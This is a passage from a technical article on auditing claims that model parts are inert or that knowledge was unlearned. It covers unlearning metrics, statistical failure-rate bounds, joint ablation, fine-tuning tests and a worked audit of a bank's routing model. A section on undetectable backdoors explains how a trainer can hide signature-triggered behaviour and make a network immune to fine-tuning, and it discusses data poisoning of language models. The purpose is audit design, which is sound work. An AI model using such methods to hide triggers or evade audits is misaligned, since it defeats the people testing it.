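where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sum covers layers where $\Delta_l^{R}$ exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that as little remains as in the retrained model.

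UDS distinguished 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it with an AUC of 0.971, the best result among 20 measures. In one example, where the forgotten answer was "historical fiction", a similar score based on the logit lens was 0.801, which suggests that the answer was mostly gone, but UDS was only 0.209. The logit lens can miss knowledge if unlearning changes how the model represents it. The chance-level result for SSIUU is therefore weak evidence that SSIUU erased the answers.

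Lee and colleagues argue that UDS could let developers skip repeated relearning tests, because the score stays stable when a model is fine-tuned or compressed. But stability doesn't show that the score predicts how much knowledge fine-tuning will restore. UDS could also miss knowledge that the model no longer activates. Suppose unlearning blocks an early step in reading the question but leaves intact the weights that store the answer. The model's later activity would not contain the answer, so the score could be close to 1, even though repairing the early step would bring the answer back.

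Internal tests can also find knowledge that didn't come from the forget set. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to revive a forgotten class in image classifiers by restoring selected features of the original model's activity. This worked for most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested. But in a model retrained without the bird images, it also raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 96–100%, depending on the layer. That model had first been pretrained on a much larger image collection, so it could already have had features useful for recognising birds.

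The intervention may also have supplied part of the answer, because Jang and colleagues amplified the difference between the original and unlearned features tenfold. A method that resets whole layers showed no recovery, but that may only mean the reset layers could not use the restored features.

FRAG has a clearer use as a first screen. It takes 25 seconds on a model with a billion weights, while the shortest relearning test Chen and colleagues used takes about 30 minutes. However, a good score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Their pruning method scored far above the others, and one pass of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets raised the pruned model's extraction strength only from 0.06 to 0.12. After ten passes, its extraction strength was 0.75, compared with 0.37 for a model that had never seen the forget set before the same fine-tuning.

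## Designing an audit of an inertness or removal claim

Chen and colleagues' pruned model still seemed to have forgotten after one pass of fine-tuning, but not after ten. An auditor who chose the number of passes after seeing both results could have supported either conclusion. Auditors should therefore write down the claim, the tests and the thresholds for success before running anything.

| Step | Choice to make | Sign that it went wrong |
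|---|---|---|
| State the claim | model version, parts, inputs, permitted changes to the weights | no possible result could contradict it |
| Fix δ | largest acceptable average loss, and which single errors count as failures | δ is smaller than the sampling error |
| Choose distributions | recent real inputs, expected shifts, rare groups that matter | most inputs are rewordings of a few originals |
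| Ablate singly and jointly | what to put in the gap, and which parts to remove together | removing parts known to matter also changes nothing |
| Fine-tune | data, learning rate, number of steps | the model learns nothing, or loses its general ability |
| Search for adversarial inputs | permitted inputs, search method, budget | the search misses a trigger that the auditor planted in a copy |
| Compare with controls | intact model, size-matched removals and, for unlearning, a model that never saw the material | the control gives the same result |
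| Report | scope, confidence level, every test run | the wording covers inputs or changes that nobody tested |

### The claim and the margin

Nobody can test the claim "this part does nothing", because that would require trying every input. A test could refute a narrower claim, such as "deleting these 12 heads lowers accuracy on English support messages by at most 0.5 points if the model isn't retrained".

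A margin on average accuracy isn't enough by itself. Suppose a part adds 50 points of accuracy on 0.2% of inputs and nothing on the rest. Removing it lowers average accuracy by $0.002 \times 50 = 0.1$ points, which is within a 0.5-point margin. Even a 50-point loss on 1% of inputs would be within that margin.

The auditor can catch such a part by also counting the inputs that the intact model gets right and the altered model gets wrong. A random sample of 3,000 inputs would contain about six that depend on the part, and about three of those would change from right to wrong. The chance of seeing no such change is about 5%.

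The audit also has to define failure early, because the definition can change which model looks worse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds other answers that should have been refusals, and the broadest adds gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Gemma almost never did, but 14.14% of its answers fell into the second group.

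### How many inputs a clean result needs

Suppose the true failure rate on $D$ is $p$, and the auditor tests $n$ independent inputs. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. With 3,000 clean inputs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, so a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail on 1,000 of them.

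If failures do occur, the auditor can use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper limit on the failure rate, which is about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit is zero when no harmful output appears. A test with no failures therefore can't distinguish a model that rarely fails from one that never does.

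The rule assumes that the inputs are independent. If 3,000 prompts consist of 100 questions with 30 rewordings each, and rewordings of the same question nearly always succeed or fail together, the sample is equivalent to little more than 100 independent inputs and the limit is close to 3%.

It also assumes that the auditor doesn't keep testing until a clean run appears. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 inputs. If a developer tests the model on ten fresh samples of that size, making only ineffective fixes between tests, the chance of at least one clean run is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%.

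*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure not seen before. The limit stays valid however often the tester checks it, and it suits a developer who fixes known failures during testing. On records of real coding sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%. The sessions contained 538 kinds of failure, so new ones kept appearing. The $3/n$ rule would give a 10% limit after only 30 inputs, but all 30 would have to be free of failures.

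If an automatic grader misses a fifth of failures, it detects failures at a rate of $0.8p$, and the upper limit on $p$ after a run with no detected failures rises to $3/(0.8n)$. Li and colleagues corrected for grader errors by comparing a random sample of the grader's labels with true labels. This reduced the number of true labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

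An auditor who runs many tests needs to allow a smaller chance of error in each. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of when to accept an image classifier's answers, divides a 5% chance of error among 315 tests. Each test then needs 171 error-free examples to certify an error rate below 5%, compared with 59 if only one test were run.

### When the inputs shift

A limit measured on $D$ can carry over to another distribution $D'$ if the auditor knows how far the two can differ. Suppose no input is more than $w$ times as common in $D'$ as in $D$. Writing $\text{fail}(x)$ for 1 if the model fails on input $x$ and 0 otherwise,

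$$p' = \sum_x D'(x)\,\text{fail}(x) \;\le\; w \sum_x D(x)\,\text{fail}(x) = w\,p.$$

With 3,000 clean inputs and $w = 100$, the limit on $D'$ is therefore 10%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 300,000 clean inputs from $D$.

Including the expected shift in the test usually takes less work. If a tenth of the test inputs come from $D'$, no input can be more than ten times as common in $D'$ as in the test mixture, so $w$ is at most 10. Then 3,000 clean inputs give a limit of 1% on $D'$. The 300 inputs from $D'$ give the same limit alone, so the calculation doesn't replace testing the shifted inputs. The calculation is most useful when the auditor knows how common each kind of input will be but can't collect many new ones.

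An input that never occurs in $D$ makes $w$ infinite. This happens when a company starts serving customers in a new language, or when an adversary can choose a failing input every time, however rare it was in the test. Li and colleagues make a related point about failure rates that can change arbitrarily from one moment to the next. Past results then contain no information about the next one, so no stopping rule can help.

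To estimate how much ordinary traffic changes, an auditor can look at earlier releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

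That factor is not an estimate of $w$, because average rates can stay steady while one kind of input becomes a hundred times more common. The factor does suggest that realistic tools and settings can matter as much as realistic prompts. Williams and colleagues also set a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. Under the $3/n$ rule, an audit needs about 100,000 clean conversations to rule out a rate that low.

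Yeast genetics gives a sense of how many conditions an auditor might have to try. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* used over a thousand assays to find an effect for nearly every deletion. Some of its strains had lost only one of their two copies of a gene. Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast reveals novel gene function*, report that 97% of such strains grow normally without stress, so effects are even harder to see after partial removal than after full removal. The result also depends on how large an effect can be and still count as inert, since 15% of the strains that survive full deletion grow slowly even in a rich medium, according to Giaever and Nislow (2014), in *The Yeast Deletion Collection*. Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, combined 14,495 screens and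 found that virtually every gene has a strong effect in at least one screen, but that the median gene has a strong effect in only 0.6% of screens. Ten randomly chosen screens would have a 6% chance of exposing such a gene, and about 500 would be needed for a 95% chance. Some of these rare effects may be noise, because "strong" means more than three standard deviations from the typical strain, and about 0.27% of values in a normal distribution are that extreme.

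### Removing parts together

If someone wants to delete 24 heads, the auditor has to test removing all 24 at once, because results from smaller groups can be badly misleading. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models and tests every combination. The models failed only when all four neurons were off, so an auditor who tested every neuron, pair and set of three would have found no failure.

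Other groups behave differently. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests all 64 subsets of six neurons that help a model use "an" before a vowel. The experimenters switched off most other neurons in the same layers, then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original (the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes). The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six neurons, 0.06 with all six and 0.68 with only the most useful one. In another group, which helps the model copy earlier text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An auditor therefore can't tell from a group's size how much redundancy it contains.

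Joint removal doesn't always reveal extra damage. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Removing two related features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. No combination tested did more harm than the sum. We would expect this if the features carry overlapping information and each still has a visible effect alone.

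The wording of the claim determines what the auditor has to remove. Removing exactly the parts in question is enough to test a claim that deleting them is harmless. To test a claim that a part has no function, the auditor also has to remove whatever might be compensating for it. Gong and colleagues' ranking makes the search for these compensating parts practical, because it needs only two test runs for each candidate plus two shared ones. With three heads already removed from GPT-2 Small, ranking the remaining 141 takes 284 runs.

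### Fine-tuning and adversarial search

The fine-tuning test should use the changes people are likely to make to the model. When someone wants to delete a component, these are the planned updates. When the claim is that a publicly downloadable model has unlearned an ability, they include deliberate attempts to restore it. The auditor should report results at several points during training.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that its critical neurons stayed critical after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that important components stay important through further training, but little evidence about whether components that look inert stay unimportant.

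An adversarial search can refute a claim that no harmful input exists by finding one. Unlike a random sample, a search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, because a better search might succeed. In that case, the auditor can report only the method, the budget and whether the same search found a trigger planted in a copy of the model.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

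Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an adversarial search can be hopeless. In their setting, a client pays someone else to train a classifier, and the trainer keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. They describe two ways to hide such a backdoor, based on different assumptions.

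One construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a checker that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. This works for any classifier, provided one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). No efficient tester without the key can then find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, so the checker is inert on every input such a tester can find. Someone who can read the weights still can't produce a valid signature, but they might notice the checker and delete it, because the construction doesn't hide it.

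The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who sees all the weights and training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay random, so that training adjusts only the output weights. For cosine units, it assumes that certain lattice problems (lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For ReLU units, it assumes that finding a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph, is hard on average. The proof doesn't cover networks in which every layer is trained, such as language models.

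Fine-tuning may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but that gradient descent never changes. Changing any single weight doesn't change the new network's output, so every gradient is zero. An auditor should therefore check that fine-tuning moves the weights, because a relearning test is uninformative if they stay fixed.

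These results leave several options open:

- The $3/n$ limit still holds on $D$, because an undetectable backdoor almost never fires on ordinary inputs.
- The client can demand proof that the training followed the agreed procedure, including a trustworthy source of random numbers. This suits a client who is buying only computing power, and producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training.
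- The client can add noise to each input and average the answers, which blocks backdoors that need only small changes to the input. More noise blocks larger changes but lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows the amount can use a larger change.
- The client can distil the classifier into a new network using ordinary inputs, since the signature backdoor leaves no trace in the answers to those inputs.

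An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In tests on four language models, both the attacker and the defender could learn a simple secret rule, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard one. The defender still needs the labelled examples, and having the model's weights doesn't supply them.

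### A worked audit

Suppose a bank uses a language model to send each customer message to the right team. The supplier wants to delete 24 attention heads to cut computing costs, and claims they do nothing. The auditor rewrites this as a claim that deleting all 24 lowers accuracy on the bank's messages by at most 0.5 points. The bank also wants a limit on how many fraud reports would go to the wrong team because of the deletion.

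The auditor draws 12,000 random messages from different customers between January and June 2026. The bank has a record of the right team for each one. Let $b$ be the number of messages that change from right to wrong after a deletion, and $c$ the number that change from wrong to right. When the net change is small, the upper limit on the loss is approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{n} + z\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n},$$

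with $z = 1.64$ for 95% confidence.

| Sample | Heads removed | $n$ | $b$ | $c$ | Net loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all messages | the most harmful of the 24, alone | 12,000 | 9 | 5 | 0.03 |
| all messages | all 24 | 12,000 | 42 | 18 | 0.20 |
| all messages | 24 others from the same layers | 12,000 | 610 | 130 | 4.00 |
| Spanish messages | all 24 | 1,000 | 140 | 20 | 12.00 |
| new sample of English messages | all 24 | 12,000 | 30 | 18 | 0.10 |

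The joint deletion passes at first. The upper limit on its average loss is 0.31 points, and the control deletion causes a loss of 4 points, so the test can detect damage. But only 1% of the messages are in Spanish, and a separate sample shows that Spanish messages lose 12 points under the joint deletion. They account for about 0.12 of the 0.20 points lost overall. The heads clearly have an effect, and if the bank expanded until 30% of its messages were in Spanish, the average loss would be about 3.7 points.

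The supplier narrows the claim to English. Because the supplier did this after seeing the results, the auditor draws a new English sample. The auditor also tests 3,000 English fraud reports from different customers, and every report that the full model had sent to the right team still goes there after the deletion.

The final statement will contain two limits, so the auditor allows each a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which keeps the chance that at least one is wrong to 5% or less. This raises $z$ to 1.96 and replaces 3 with $-\ln 0.025 = 3.69$. The limit on lost accuracy is $0.10 + 0.113 = 0.213$ points, and the limit on newly misdirected fraud reports is $3.69/3{,}000$, or 0.123%.

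The bank plans to add a new category of message later. The auditor fine-tunes the full and reduced models on the same examples from that category, five times each with different random seeds. On new messages in the category, the full model averages 91% and the reduced model averages 84%, with a gap of at least 6 points in every run. The statement therefore can't cover a model that the bank retrains.

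Finally, the auditor runs an automatic search that tries up to 1,000 small edits to each of 500 fraud reports. It fools the full model on 61 reports and the reduced one on 64. With the 24 control heads removed instead, it succeeds on 240, so the search can detect at least some weaknesses. The similar results for the first two models are reassuring, but they don't limit what a better attack could do. The supplier also trained the model, so the auditor can't rule out a hidden backdoor. The strongest sentence the auditor can sign is:

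> Deleting these 24 heads from the tested version of the model, with no other change to its weights, lowers accuracy by at most 0.22 percentage points on English messages like those the bank received from January to June 2026. It also sends to the wrong team at most 0.13% of the English fraud reports from the same traffic that the full model would have sent to the right team. We have 95% confidence that both limits hold.
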